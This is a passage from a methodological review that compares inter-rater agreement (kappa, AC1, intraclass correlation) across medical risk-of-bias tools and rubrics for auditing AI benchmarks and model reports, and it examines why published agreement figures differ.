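Some teams report much higher agreement with RoB 2. *Effectiveness of Adult Health Promotion Interventions Delivered Through Professional Sport* reports a kappa of 0.91 between two reviewers. In *The effectiveness of preoperative rehabilitation programmes on postoperative outcomes*, a review of knee surgery trials, two reviewers agreed on 83% of domain ratings, with a kappa of 0.73. *Effects of movement behaviors on preschoolers’ cognition* reports a kappa of 0.78.

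These numbers may be accurate, but they measure agreement between people on the same team. Colleagues who have discussed the tool, practised together and agreed on rules for doubtful cases will tend to make the same assumptions. Armijo-Olivo and colleagues' results show how much this can matter. The same panel rated the same trials in both comparisons, and kappa was 0.55 within the panel but 0.02 between the panel and Cochrane. One of the 17 Cochrane reviews in that study had reported 100% agreement between its own assessors, but its evidence was at high risk of bias by Cochrane's ratings and unclear risk by the panel's.

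A team can also agree on a misreading of the tool. The preschool review names RoB 2 as its instrument but describes an overall rating of "unclear", which RoB 2 does not have, and lists items from the original tool such as "other potential sources of bias". The team's kappa of 0.78 shows that its members understood some scale in the same way, but evidently not the published one. D'Souza and colleagues cite a 2024 study of 267 non-Cochrane reviews, 82% of which wrongly used RoB 2 to rate whole trials instead of individual results. In their own paper, written to help others apply the tool, they mistakenly say that a trial cannot be at low risk in the deviations domain if carers knew the assignments. Sterne and colleagues' revision was meant to allow this, and a later entry in the same table relies on it.

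Shared habits are only one possible explanation. Reviewers can also rate trials more consistently when the treatments are similar and the reports are clear. Teams may also be more likely to publish a kappa when it is high. In Armijo-Olivo and colleagues' study, 15 of the 17 Cochrane reviews had no formal evaluation of agreement.

Kappa can also make reviewers look more reliable than they are when it pools ratings from different domains, as the single kappa in the knee surgery review does. If two reviewers both rated every trial "high" on blinding and "low" on randomisation, their pooled kappa would be a perfect 1, even though they had not distinguished any trial from another within either domain. Kappa calculated separately for each domain would be undefined.

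None of the three reviews had outsiders repeat the ratings, so it is unknown how closely a different team would agree with them. A second reviewer from the same team catches slips and overlooked sentences, but has usually learned the same rules for doubtful cases. A within-team kappa of 0.91 is therefore weak evidence that another team would reach the same ratings. Having another team re-rate a sample of the trials without seeing the original scores would test this.

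## How far reviewers agree on other medical studies, including studies of medical AI

Randomised trials all have much the same design, but AI evaluations vary. They have more in common with medicine's observational studies, reviews that pool earlier research, and tests of models that predict disease or read scans. Each kind of study has its own rating tools. When separate teams, or reviewers recruited for a reliability study, use these tools, agreement coefficients for the overall rating mostly fall between 0.1 and 0.55. Teams that measure their own agreement report coefficients as high as 0.98 with some of the same tools.

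### Studies without random assignment

ROBINS-I is Cochrane's tool for studies that compare treatments without randomly assigning patients. Reviewers imagine the randomised trial that the study resembles and judge how bias could have made the study's result differ from the trial's. They rate the risk of bias in each of seven domains as low, moderate, serious or critical, or record "no information". The first domain is confounding, which means differences between the patient groups that could account for the result.

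Saadi, Hasan and colleagues (2024), in *Real‐world evaluation of interconsensus agreement of risk of bias tools*, measured agreement between review teams by comparing their published ratings. They searched 903 systematic reviews that cited ROBINS-I and found 171 studies that at least two of the reviews had rated for the same outcome. The overall ratings matched 63% of the time, with a kappa of 0.40 (interval 0.28 to 0.53). Kappa for individual domains ranged from 0.13 for measurement of outcomes to 0.40 for confounding. These kappas are unweighted, so a near miss counts the same as a large disagreement. However, each published rating was probably already a consensus between two reviewers, which should have removed simple mistakes.

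Reviewers use such ratings in GRADE, a four-level scale for the certainty of a body of evidence. If one team rates a study "moderate" and another "serious", two guideline panels can assign different levels of certainty to the same evidence.

The domains on which reviewers agree most and least vary from study to study. Confounding had the highest kappa in Saadi and colleagues' study, but they cite an earlier study by Jeyaraman and colleagues in which it had the lowest agreement. Missing data had the lowest percent agreement in Saadi and colleagues' study but the highest agreement between individual reviewers in Jeyaraman and colleagues' study. In a third study, by Zhang and colleagues, reviewers agreed least on deviations from the intended treatment, which had the highest percent agreement in Saadi and colleagues' study. One poor kappa is therefore weak evidence that a criterion is badly worded,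 since the topic or the reviewers may be the cause.

Agreement also varies widely with the Newcastle-Ottawa Scale, an older tool for the same kinds of study. Saadi and colleagues cite one comparison between reviewers' scores and those of the original studies' authors, which found kappas from −0.06 to 0.15, and another study that reported 0.52. The authors in the first comparison were scoring their own work, which may have affected agreement.

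### Reviews of other studies

Reviewers use ROB-ME to judge whether a meta-analysis lacks evidence because researchers left unwelcome results unpublished. In *Variation observed in consensus judgments between pairs of reviewers*, Kanukula, McKenzie and colleagues (2023) randomly sorted eight assessors into four pairs. Two pairs rated each of 42 nutrition meta-analyses, and each pair agreed on its ratings before the researchers compared them with the other pair's. Agreement on the overall rating, measured by Gwet's coefficient with partial credit for near misses, was 0.47, with a wide interval of 0.14 to 0.80.

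The two pairs gave the same rating to only 18 of the 42 meta-analyses. For another 18, one pair chose "some concerns" and the other "high risk". Among the 35 that neither pair rated "low risk", the pairs agreed on 17, about as many as expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa for all 42, with no partial credit for adjacent ratings, is 0.02.

Differences in searching skill can explain little of this disagreement, because the researchers had already collected the protocols and study reports, partly filled in the forms and drawn the plots. The pairs agreed least on a question about funnel plots, giving the same answer for 52% of the meta-analyses. Funnel plots chart each study's result against its precision and can look lopsided when results are missing. Many of the plots contained five studies or fewer, and some pairs saw a pattern in them while others thought there were too few points to show anything.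 The assessors had a manual and videos, but no worked examples.

AMSTAR 2 and ROBIS are tools for rating systematic reviews. AMSTAR 2 has 16 items on how well a review was done, such as whether two people extracted the data. ROBIS has 21 questions on whether choices made in the review could have biased its findings, and further questions for the summary judgements. Gates, Gates and colleagues (2020) tested both tools and the original AMSTAR on 30 reviews of randomised trials. Kaiser, Pfahlberg and colleagues (2023), in *Inter-Rater Agreement in Assessing Risk of Bias in Melanoma Prediction Studies*, summarise the agreement between reviewers in that test as an AC1 of 0.5 to 0.8 for the two versions of AMSTAR and −0.2 to 0.6 for ROBIS.

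Clearer guidance does not explain AMSTAR's advantage. Lunny, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the methodological quality and risk of bias in 200 systematic reviews*, describe the ROBIS guidance as explicit and the AMSTAR 2 guidance as open to personal interpretation. They wrote their own decision rules for both tools and had 27 volunteers practise on at least three reviews each. A senior assessor then checked most of the work. Across 166 reviews, agreement on individual items ranged from 59% on whether the search was comprehensive to 93% on whether the synthesis included all the studies it should have.

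These percentages are not corrected for chance, and a checker who sees the first answer may tend to leave it unchanged. Agreement was only 65% on whether two people had extracted the data, which looks like a plain fact, so low agreement was not limited to matters of judgement. All seven items below 70% belong to both tools, so the counting method may have lowered their percentages.

Reviewers use AMSTAR-PF, a newer related tool, to rate reviews of factors that predict how a disease will progress. In *Agreement testing of AMSTAR-PF, a tool for quality appraisal of systematic reviews* (2026), agreement averaged 0.68 within pairs of appraisers and 0.46 between pairs. This gap is in the same direction as the one between Armijo-Olivo's panel and Cochrane, but smaller.

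### Prediction models

Reviewers use PROBAST, a 2019 tool, to rate studies that develop or test models for predicting disease. These studies resemble AI evaluations quite closely, since researchers typically run a model on cases with known outcomes and report how well it did. The tool has 20 signalling questions in four domains: participants, predictors (the information the model uses), outcome and analysis. The overall risk of bias is rated low, high or unclear, based on the worst domain.

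Kaiser and colleagues gave six reviewers 42 studies of models for melanoma risk. None of them had used PROBAST before. They rated 20 studies with only the published guidance, then discussed each item and settled their disagreements. They rated the other 22 using a manual of rules for melanoma studies based on those decisions. The table shows averages over the 15 possible pairs of reviewers.

| Domain | Percent agreement, before and after | AC1, before and after | Cohen's kappa, before and after |
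|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 53%, 62% | 0.36, 0.46 | 0.17, 0.40 |
| Predictors | 47%, 49% | 0.28, 0.30 | 0.02, 0.17 |
| Outcome | 64%, 81% | 0.53, 0.78 | 0.18, 0.31 |
| Analysis | 40%, 52% | 0.14, 0.30 | 0.13, 0.29 |
| Overall rating | 38%, 61% | 0.10, 0.47 | 0.13, 0.26 |

For the overall rating, AC1 rose almost fivefold, but kappa only doubled. The averages imply that the agreement expected by chance under Cohen's formula rose from about 0.28 to about 0.47, because the reviewers' ratings had become concentrated in fewer categories. Some of the gain may therefore come from reviewers defaulting to the same rating rather than getting better at telling studies apart. Which domain looks most reliable after training also depends on the coefficient. The outcome domain has the highest AC1, although 85% of its ratings were "low", and the participants domain has the highest kappa.

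Before training, AC1 for the overall rating ranged from −0.27 for one pair of reviewers to 0.87 for another. If Kaiser and colleagues had recruited only two reviewers, they could have published either figure. Most published kappas come from one pair. Kaiser and colleagues cite a study by Venema and colleagues of heart disease models, in which two reviewers reached 0.33. In *Risk prediction models for cognitive impairment*, two reviewers of 19 studies reached 0.78, but neither result is much help in predicting how a third reviewer would rate the same studies.

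Larger studies have found very different levels of agreement between reviewers using PROBAST. *Systematic metareview of prediction studies demonstrates stable trends in bias* (2023) took ratings from 139 published reviews and found kappas of 0.04 to 0.26 for the domains and −0.14 to 0.49 for individual signalling questions. In a review of 760 COVID-19 models, 27 pairs of assessors reached agreement of about 0.8 on the overall rating. They had decided beforehand how to judge certain items, and their agreement was measured with a coefficient that, unlike kappa, does not drop when most ratings are the same.

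All these figures are for the 2019 version. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) updates the tool to cover models built with machine learning and splits it into one part for model development and another for model evaluation.

### Radiomics

Radiomics is a branch of medical image analysis in which researchers extract many measurements from scans and use them, often with machine learning, to classify a disease or predict its course. Lambin and colleagues proposed the radiomics quality score in 2017. Its 16 items add points for good practice and deduct points for some omissions, giving totals from −8 to 36.

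In *Reproducibility of radiomics quality score* (Akinci D'Antonoli, Cavallo and colleagues, 2023), two groups of three reviewers scored 33 papers from one journal. The intraclass correlation for the total score was 0.55 in the untrained group and 0.30 in the group that had practised on one article with an experienced reviewer. With only three reviewers per group and overlapping confidence intervals, this difference is not evidence that training reduces agreement. Kappa for single items ranged from −0.12 to 0.75.

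Much of the trouble comes from the items on the list. Reviewers found the item on "biological correlates" the most confusing, because most authors claim some link to biology in passing. Almost no clinical study earns the point for a phantom study (a test on an artificial object), because researchers usually run phantom studies separately.

The weights make the problem worse. A registered prospective study earns 7 points, but some papers analyse old data and add a test set that the researchers collected prospectively. A reviewer who wrongly counts such a paper as a prospective study adds 7 points to its total. The papers' average totals ranged only from 2.5 to 16, so this one mistake is worth about half the difference between the highest and lowest scores.

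Two of the 33 papers included their authors' own scores, 27 and 23, while the six reviewers gave those papers average scores of 14.8 and 12.8. Two papers are weak evidence that authors overrate their own work, but developers who score their own AI evaluations have the same incentive to do so.

In a third group, reviewers scored 17 of the papers twice, a month apart. The more experienced reviewers nearly reproduced their own totals, with intraclass correlations of 0.91 to 0.99, while a less experienced reviewer reached 0.52. They may have remembered some of their earlier scores. But carelessness would have lowered these correlations too, so reviewers probably disagree with each other because each interprets the items in their own consistent way, which telling them to take more care would not fix.

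METRICS, the successor, addresses several of these complaints. A large international group chose its 30 items through rounds of structured voting. It has a web calculator and conditions that exclude items irrelevant to a given study. Akinci D'Antonoli, Cavallo and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility of methodological radiomics score (METRICS)*, repeated the experiment with 34 new papers. Despite the better design, agreement was not clearly higher than with the earlier tool. The intraclass correlation was 0.39 for three untrained reviewers and 0.43 for three who had scored three practice papers and discussed them for an hour.

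Experience may matter more than the hour of training did. Agreement between the most experienced reviewers in each group was 0.87, although only one of them had been trained. It was 0.38 between the two beginners and 0.34 between the two intermediates. But the 0.87 comes from a single pair of experts, who appear from the author list to work in the same department in Naples, so they may have shared habits before the study began.

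Averaging several reviewers' scores raises reliability slowly. If a single reviewer's intraclass correlation is ρ, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k reviewers:

reliability = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With the trained group's reliability of 0.43, three reviewers together would reach about 0.70, the guideline figure for comparing groups of trials. Judging a single study calls for 0.90, which would take 12 reviewers.

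### Why the same tools can score 0.96

Other teams report far higher agreement with both radiomics tools. In *Evaluating the quality of radiomics-based studies for endometrial cancer*, the intraclass correlation was 0.96 for METRICS and 0.90 for the older score, and novices agreed with each other on METRICS as well as experts did. *Quality appraisal of radiomics-based studies on chondrosarcoma using METhodological RadiomICs Score (METRICS)* reports 0.96 and 0.98 for three readers. Two readers in *Advancing Pediatric Sarcomas through Radiomics* reached 0.89 on METRICS.

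Shared conventions are one likely cause, as with the trial tools. *Systematic review with radiomics quality score of cholangiocarcinoma* reports that published intraclass correlations for the older score ranged from 0.57 to 0.99, and that its authors knew of no such comparison between readers from different institutions.

An intraclass correlation also rises when the papers differ widely in quality. METRICS scores for the chondrosarcoma papers ran from 37% to 95%. The two reliability studies drew on leading journals over a few weeks, so their papers may have been more alike. Reviewers can also disagree widely about one paper even when the coefficient is high. One reader gave a chondrosarcoma study 37% and the other two gave it 54%.

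Some of the difference may come from which version of the statistic a team reports. Scores for 13 of the chondrosarcoma papers give about 0.90 for a single reader and 0.97 for the average of three, which suggests that the published 0.96 describes the average. *Radiomics for differentiating radiation-induced brain injury from recurrence in gliomas* reports METRICS values of 0.63 for one reader and 0.84 for the average of three.

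### A checklist for studies of generative AI

*A Preliminary Checklist (METRICS) to Standardize the Design and Reporting of Studies* introduces a tool, also called METRICS, for studies that test generative models on health care questions. It covers almost the same material as a rubric for AI evaluations. Its nine items include the model tested, when it was tested, the number of queries, the wording of prompts and whether the researchers randomised their choice of queries.

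Kappa was 0.96 for the count of queries, 0.82 for the model and 0.56 for transparency. These are high for single items, and the order makes sense because a reviewer can look up a count but has to judge transparency. However, the figures come from the paper that introduced the checklist, so the raters probably knew what each item was meant to measure. Kappa for the overall score was only 0.38. This is compatible with the higher item figures, because an average over nine items can take many values and two raters will seldom arrive at exactly the same one.

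### The results side by side

The table gives the main results. The statistics differ, so a small gap between two rows means nothing.

| Tool and source | Raters | Studies | Statistic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROBINS-I, Saadi and colleagues | Separate review teams | 171 | Kappa | Overall 0.40; domains 0.13 to 0.40 |
| ROB-ME, Kanukula and colleagues | Four pairs, two per study | 42 | Gwet's coefficient | Overall 0.47; questions 0.39 to 0.76 |
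| AMSTAR and AMSTAR 2, Gates and colleagues | Reviewers at different centres | 30 | AC1 | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| ROBIS, Gates and colleagues | Reviewers at different centres | 30 | AC1 | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| AMSTAR 2 and ROBIS, Lunny and colleagues | Assessor and senior checker | 166 | Percent agreement | Items 59% to 93% |
| PROBAST before training, Kaiser and colleagues | Six | 20 | Mean kappa | Overall 0.13; domains 0.02 to 0.18 |
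| PROBAST after training, Kaiser and colleagues | Same six | 22 | Mean kappa | Overall 0.26; domains 0.17 to 0.40 |
| Radiomics quality score, Akinci D’Antonoli and colleagues, 2023 | Three untrained, three trained | 33 | Intraclass correlation | 0.55 untrained; 0.30 trained |
| METRICS for radiomics, Akinci D’Antonoli and colleagues, 2025 | Three untrained, three trained | 34 | Intraclass correlation | 0.39 untrained; 0.43 trained |
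| METRICS for radiomics, *Evaluating the quality of radiomics-based studies for endometrial cancer* | Experts and novices on one project | 68 | Intraclass correlation | 0.96 |

As with the trial tools, reviewers mostly agree more when they can look up an answer than when they have to use their own judgement. In the PROBAST study, percent agreement was highest for the outcome domain, where melanoma has an established definition and standard diagnostic procedures. Before training, it was lowest for the analysis domain, which requires statistical judgement. In the glioma review, mean kappa was 0.79 for the METRICS conditions, which ask whether a group of items applies to the study at all, and 0.44 for the items themselves. There are exceptions, such as the item on double data extraction. *Inter-rater agreement and reliability of the COSMIN* cites another case, a test of a reporting checklist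 for diagnostic studies in which kappa ranged from −0.03 to 1.00.

For ROBINS-I, kappa was as high for the overall rating as for the domain with the best agreement, but for PROBAST before training, reviewers agreed less often on the overall rating than on any single domain. Two long series of meetings and a written manual were associated with better agreement on PROBAST, while an hour or less of preparation made no clear difference to agreement on either radiomics tool.

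### Features that could carry over to AI evaluations

Researchers have tested these tools as a whole, so the contribution of any single feature is largely a guess. The conditions in METRICS, which determine whether later items apply, have the best quantitative support. The older radiomics score has no such conditions, so models that do not output probabilities automatically lose points on its calibration item. A rubric for AI evaluations could have reviewers first check whether a language model graded the answers and, if so, assess how the developers checked the grader. Reviewers would rarely disagree on the first question, and an evaluation with exact-match scoring would not lose points on the second.

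Writing separate rules for each kind of study also looks promising. Kaiser and colleagues' manual was for melanoma models, not prediction models in general. A rubric for AI evaluations might likewise need separate rules for benchmarks and for tests of dangerous capabilities, because "enough test questions" means different things for each. PROBAST+AI similarly separates building a model from evaluating it. Reviewers can do the same to avoid marking down a sound test for poor documentation of the model's training.

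Lunny and colleagues decided in advance which result assessors would rate. If a review did not name its primary outcome, assessors used the one in the power calculation or the first one mentioned. Reports on AI models often make dozens of claims, and two reviewers who pick different claims will disagree even if they apply every criterion identically.

Kaiser and colleagues also had assessors copy a passage from the review to support each answer and mark that support as clear, weak, contradictory or absent. They note that two reviewers could disagree because one missed something or because both read the same words differently. A team can't tell which happened from the scores alone, but comparing the quotations can show whether it needs a second reader to catch omissions or a better rule for interpreting a passage that both reviewers found.

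## How far reviewers of AI evaluations have agreed so far

Reviewers of AI evaluations have mostly agreed about as poorly on single criteria as reviewers of medical studies have. Two coders who recorded what benchmark papers and developers' reports disclose reached a median kappa of 0.21. Experts who reviewed benchmark papers agreed almost every time on some questions and no more often than chance on others. One pair of trained coders reached a kappa of 0.87, but they used their rubric to record what a benchmark tests rather than how sound it is.

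### Scores settled by discussion

Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024), in *BetterBench*, scored 24 AI benchmarks on 46 criteria, such as whether the developers define the ability they are testing and whether they supply a script that reproduces their results. A benchmark earns 15 points for fully meeting a criterion, 10 for partly meeting it, 5 for mentioning it without meeting it, and 0 otherwise. Three authors first scored the same benchmark to find criteria they understood differently, and then clarified the scoring guidance. Then at least two authors reviewed each benchmark independently before agreeing on a final score. They reached agreement every time, so they never needed a third reviewer to decide.

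Every pair of reviewers reached consensus, but the main text of the paper doesn't report how far apart they started. Their initial disagreements matter because some averages are close to the pass mark. Reuel and colleagues treat a mean of 10 as the sign of a reasonably good benchmark, and the mean for the 14 design criteria was 10.8. If reviewers had marked three of those criteria one step lower, the mean would have been 9.7. Disagreements are less likely to affect comparisons between benchmarks whose scores are far apart. MMLU, a broad test of exam questions, scored 5.5 overall and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, scored 11.0, a gap equivalent to more than one step on every criterion.

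*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) scores the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using a rubric based on STREAM, a standard for what developers should disclose about tests of a model's chemical and biological capabilities. For each criterion, the rubric lists what a report must contain for partial credit and for full credit. Two of the three authors independently assessed the OpenAI and Anthropic reports, but only one made the first assessment of the Gemini report, for lack of time. All three then discussed every judgement and settled a few lasting disagreements by majority vote. The companies' safety teams could object before the scores became final.

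Reed and colleagues published their reasons for each judgement, so outsiders can dispute them, but they did not report how often the two analysts agreed. Under STREAM, developers should report this kind of agreement when people grade a model's answers. The three authors had also helped to write STREAM, so even high agreement would not have shown that outsiders can apply it consistently. They acknowledge that reasonable observers using the same rubric could disagree with some of their assessments.

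Pallikala and Hariprasad (2026), in *EEFA*, plan to measure agreement but have not yet done so. Their rubric covers ethical behaviour by AI agents, and they plan to audit 12 benchmarks with it. Two trained raters would independently score six of the 12, with a target kappa of 0.70. The rubric has 21 sub-criteria, so the raters would produce 126 pairs of scores but only six for each sub-criterion. A single disagreement could therefore decide whether a sub-criterion reaches the target. A kappa for all 126 pairs would be more stable, but it could exceed 0.70 even if the raters disagreed badly on several sub-criteria.

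### Thirty questions about benchmark papers

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and reported reviewer agreement for each question. They assigned papers to 29 experts by field. One reviewer coded each paper, and a second coded a random sample of 46. For most questions, both reviewers answered for 41 of those papers. Across 30 questions, the reviewers agreed 68% of the time on average, and the mean Brennan-Prediger coefficient was 0.524.

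The coefficients behind that mean vary widely, with six questions above 0.80 and eleven below 0.40. Reviewers agreed for 39 of 41 papers on whether the benchmark was publicly available, a coefficient of 0.94. They agreed for only 13 papers on how closely the task resembled real use (0.15), and for 22 on whether the paper explicitly defined the phenomenon it set out to measure (0.07).

The question of which parts of a dataset the developers provide (a test, training or validation set) has a slightly higher coefficient than availability, at 0.95, but only because of a lenient rule. For questions on which reviewers could tick several options, Bean and colleagues divided the number of options both reviewers had ticked by the number either had ticked, and counted any result above 0.3 as agreement. If one reviewer ticked only "test" and the other ticked all three, the result would be 0.33, which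 counts as agreement. Even with this rule, the coefficient was only 0.12 for how the developers had chosen their test questions.

The Brennan-Prediger coefficient does not account for how common each answer is, so these figures are hard to compare with the kappas from medicine. The table therefore adds a rough Cohen's kappa for the eight yes-or-no questions about a paper's content. This estimate assumes that each answer was as common in the double-coded sample as in the whole review.

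| Question | Papers agreed on, of 41 | Brennan-Prediger | More common answer | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the model's outputs alone suffice to compute the score? | 39 | 0.90 | Yes, 93% | 0.63 |
| Does the paper give a human baseline? | 33 | 0.61 | No, 68% | 0.55 |
| Does the paper describe metadata, such as topic or difficulty? | 31 | 0.51 | Yes, 72% | 0.40 |
| Does the scoring use prompts that include worked examples? | 30 | 0.46 | No, 73% | 0.32 |
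| Does the paper compare its results with those of similar benchmarks? | 25 | 0.22 | No, 65% | 0.15 |
| Does the paper give scores for parts of the task? | 29 | 0.41 | Yes, 80% | 0.09 |
| Do the claims stay within the scope of the definition? | 38 | 0.85 | Yes, 96% | 0.04 |
| Does the paper define the phenomenon? | 22 | 0.07 | Yes, 78% | −0.34 |

The median of the eight approximate kappas is 0.23, and each is uncertain because it comes from only 41 papers. For the last question, two reviewers who each answered "yes" at random 78% of the time would agree on about 66% of papers. The real reviewers agreed on 54%, so there is no sign that they agreed more than chance would produce, though the shortfall could be luck in a sample this small.

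Bean and colleagues report that agreement was high on structured, objective questions and lower on interpretive ones, and they suggest improving the definitions. However, reviewers also disagreed on some objective questions. They gave different answers about the human baseline, which a reviewer can look up, for eight of the 41 papers, and about whether the authors came from universities, companies or both for 11 papers. The codebook may have caused some of this disagreement. It describes a mixed team as having "multiple authors from industry and academia", so it is unclear how to classify a paper with nine university authors and one from a company.

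Reviewers agreed on 39 of 41 papers about whether the task could plausibly measure the phenomenon at all, although this is a matter of opinion. Most benchmarks accepted by a leading conference probably pass such an undemanding test, so agreement may be high because nearly every answer was "yes", as it was for the question about overclaiming.

Bean and colleagues report that 78% of benchmark papers define what they measure. Reviewers often disagreed on this question, but the percentage could still be about right if some were too strict and others too generous. The published dataset's answers for individual papers are much less reliable and deserve little weight, because a second reviewer gave a different answer for 19 of 41 papers.

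### Two outside coders and a fixed manual

Angulo and colleagues asked only what a document discloses, which should be easier to agree on than whether the work is sound. They also took more precautions than most. The two coders had not helped design the rubric and worked from a preregistered manual. The manual listed words to search for before recording something as absent, and the coders had to cite a page for anything they found. After the coders practised on nine documents and discussed their disagreements, the researchers corrected five rules. The main agreement figures come from 29 documents that both coders scored afterwards.

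The coders scored each criterion 2 for full disclosure, 1 for partial and 0 for none, or marked it "not applicable". Kappa and AC2 in the table count scores one step apart as partial agreement.

| What the document discloses | Same code | Weighted kappa (95% interval) | AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for subgroups | 45% | 0.18 (−0.12 to 0.47) | 0.43 |
| How the testers ran the model, including software and number of attempts | 48% | 0.10 (−0.10 to 0.32) | 0.63 |
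| Checks for test questions in the training data | 69% | 0.33 (0.02 to 0.63) | 0.68 |
| Checks for source material in the training data | 79% | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) | 0.89 |
| Whether the model's training ended before the answers became known | 83% | 0.31 (−0.06 to 0.76) | 0.88 |
| Checks for familiar question patterns | 79% | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) | 0.77 |
| Precautions against finding answers during the test | 55% | 0.24 (−0.01 to 0.48) | 0.50 |
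| Whether others can generate fresh questions | 59% | 0.35 (0.11 to 0.58) | 0.69 |

For three criteria, on source material, dates and question patterns, nearly every code was 0, so kappa is largely uninformative. For the other five, Angulo and colleagues had decided in advance that an AC2 of at least 0.6 would be adequate. Three met this threshold, and the paper describes them as reliable enough for outsiders to code from the manual. That description is generous for one of the three, the criterion on how the testers ran the model. The coders agreed on its code for fewer than half of the documents, and its kappa was 0.10. It passed because AC2 counts near misses as partial agreement and is calculated on the assumption that little agreement occurs by chance.

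A single kappa for all eight criteria together is 0.46, higher than for any one of them. The coders had not agreed more often. With partial credit, their agreement was 0.759 whether Angulo and colleagues pooled the criteria or averaged them. But the agreement expected by chance fell from 0.693 to 0.554:

Averaged over criteria: (0.759 − 0.693) / (1 − 0.693) = 0.21

Pooled: (0.759 − 0.554) / (1 − 0.554) = 0.46

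Pooling the criteria gives the coders credit for differences between them, as it did for the knee surgery trials. Almost every document has some information on how the testers ran the model, while almost none has any on source material. Angulo and colleagues therefore treat the separate kappas for each criterion as their main result.

One coder later rescored five documents without looking at the first scores, and reached a kappa of 0.84. The other coder was supposed to do the same but did not, for lack of time and money. With only five documents, the 0.84 almost certainly pools the criteria, so it should be compared with 0.46, not 0.21. The gap is still large, which suggests that the coder applied the manual fairly consistently but differently from the other coder. Similarly, the experienced radiomics reviewers nearly reproduced their own scores but disagreed with one another.

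### Where the two coders parted

Some of the disagreement in scores may have arisen because the coders were scoring different tests. Many documents report dozens of tests, so the manual told the coders to score the first capability result in the main text. Even with this mechanical rule, they picked the same benchmark for only 25 of 35 documents.

The coders also disagreed about which documents belonged in the study. For three of the 41, only one coder thought the document met the rules for inclusion. Angulo and colleagues left these three out of the agreement figures and describe them as the hardest in the sample, so the published kappas may slightly overstate agreement.

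One problem that stood out in the scores concerned how the testers ran the model. A document could earn full marks on this only if it identified the "harness", the software that feeds questions to a model and collects its answers. For 11 documents, one coder thought the description was good enough and the other did not.

The second problem was when to mark a criterion as not applicable. The criterion on precautions against looking up answers during a test doesn't apply to a model that can only answer from memory. One coder asked whether it covered only internet access. The researchers told both coders, in the same words, that any route to outside information counted, including a file system or a search index. Both coders changed some scores but still disagreed on 18 of 35 documents. In ten of those 18, only one coder had marked the criterion "not applicable". One coder, for example, used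 "not applicable" for several tests in which an agent plainly had access to a code repository.

Angulo and colleagues' counts only partly support their conclusion that coders disagreed mainly about when a criterion applies, not about what a document states. The coders gave different codes in 98 of 280 cases, and only ten of those involved "not applicable". Adding the other eight disagreements about precautions and the 11 about the harness brings the total to 29, or 30% of the disagreements.

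Angulo and colleagues also attribute much of the remaining disagreement to the distinction between partial and full disclosure. When they merged those two codes, pooled kappa rose from 0.46 to 0.56, compared with 0.49 when they merged "absent" with "partial" instead. But percent agreement rose more with the second merger (from 65% to 78%) than with the first (from 65% to 73%). The coders therefore seem to have disagreed at least as often about whether a document disclosed anything relevant as about whether it disclosed enough.

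The coders also agreed more often on system cards, giving the same code 75% of the time, than on benchmark papers (60%) or third-party reports (59%). System cards were easier to code because they disclosed so little about each test. None of the 12 cards disclosed anything on four of the eight criteria, and on two others only two cards disclosed anything, and only in part.

These disagreements were large enough to change the study's findings. After an author settled the disputes, 39% of documents counted as fully reporting scores for subgroups. The figure would have been 14% if every dispute had gone to the stricter coder and 51% if every dispute had gone to the more generous one. The corresponding range for precautions against finding answers during the test was 0% to 45%.

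### A rubric with much higher agreement

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, report a kappa of 0.87 for 16 benchmarks. Their rubric covers eight skills a model needs to work with its users, including handling unclear requests, remembering earlier turns in a conversation, and helping people check its answers. For each skill, a benchmark scores 0 if it does not test it, 1 if it tests it partly or incidentally, and 2 if it measures it explicitly.

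Two trained coders, neither of them an author, scored each benchmark independently. For every score above 0, they had to copy a supporting passage from the benchmark's paper and note the page. A pilot with two benchmarks revealed two unclear anchors, which Vishwarupe and colleagues clarified before the coders scored the rest.

The coders first scored 11 benchmarks on eight criteria and agreed on 81 of 88 pairs of scores, for a kappa of 0.85. They later added five more benchmarks and agreed on 39 of 40 pairs. Kappa recalculated from the published scores and list of disagreements matches the published figure for the first 11 benchmarks, but is 0.86 rather than 0.87 for all 16 and 0.89 rather than 0.93 for the last five. Leaving out the two pilot benchmarks lowers kappa for the first 11 only slightly, to 0.84.

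Agreement between the two coders on individual criteria, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.58 to 1.00 for the first 11 benchmarks. It was lowest for unclear requests, because the coders had trouble deciding whether a benchmark measured clarification or only involved it. Kappa was undefined for help with checking answers, because both coders gave every benchmark a 0.

In seven of the eight disagreements, the same coder gave the higher score. WildBench, a benchmark built from real conversations with chatbots, accounted for three of them. It includes conversations of up to five turns but scores only the model's last response. One coder gave it a 2 for memory of earlier turns and the other gave it a 1, and a senior adjudicator settled on 1. A consistent difference in generosity is easier to correct than scattered errors, because the coders can discuss the threshold for each score and then apply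 it to every benchmark.

### Why the two results differ

Angulo and colleagues found a median kappa of 0.21 for single criteria, while Vishwarupe and colleagues published a kappa of 0.87 for all criteria pooled. Comparing these two figures makes the results look further apart than they should, but most of the gap remains when both studies are measured the same way. The pooled kappas are 0.46 and 0.87, and the median kappas for single criteria are 0.21 and 0.85. Pooling made little difference to the second study. For its first 11 benchmarks, kappa is about 0.81 when averaged over criteria in the same way as for the first study, and 0.85 when pooled.

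Agreed zeros also raise the second study's agreement rate, but not by enough to explain the result. Of its 128 final scores, 93 are 0, and many of those are obvious. TruthfulQA, for instance, asks a model single questions, so it clearly doesn't test memory across a conversation. In 39 cases, at least one coder gave a score above 0, and the coders agreed exactly on 31 of them. That is about 79%, compared with 94% overall, but 79% is still well above the 65% that Angulo's coders reached with their zeros included.

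The questions each study asked probably explain more of the difference. Vishwarupe and colleagues asked what a benchmark is meant to score, which its paper usually explains at length because that is the benchmark's selling point. Angulo and colleagues asked about precautions and procedures that a document may mention only briefly or leave out, and their coders had to decide how much detail was enough. Vishwarupe's coders also had only one benchmark to score per paper, while Angulo's coders first had to pick out one test from a long report.

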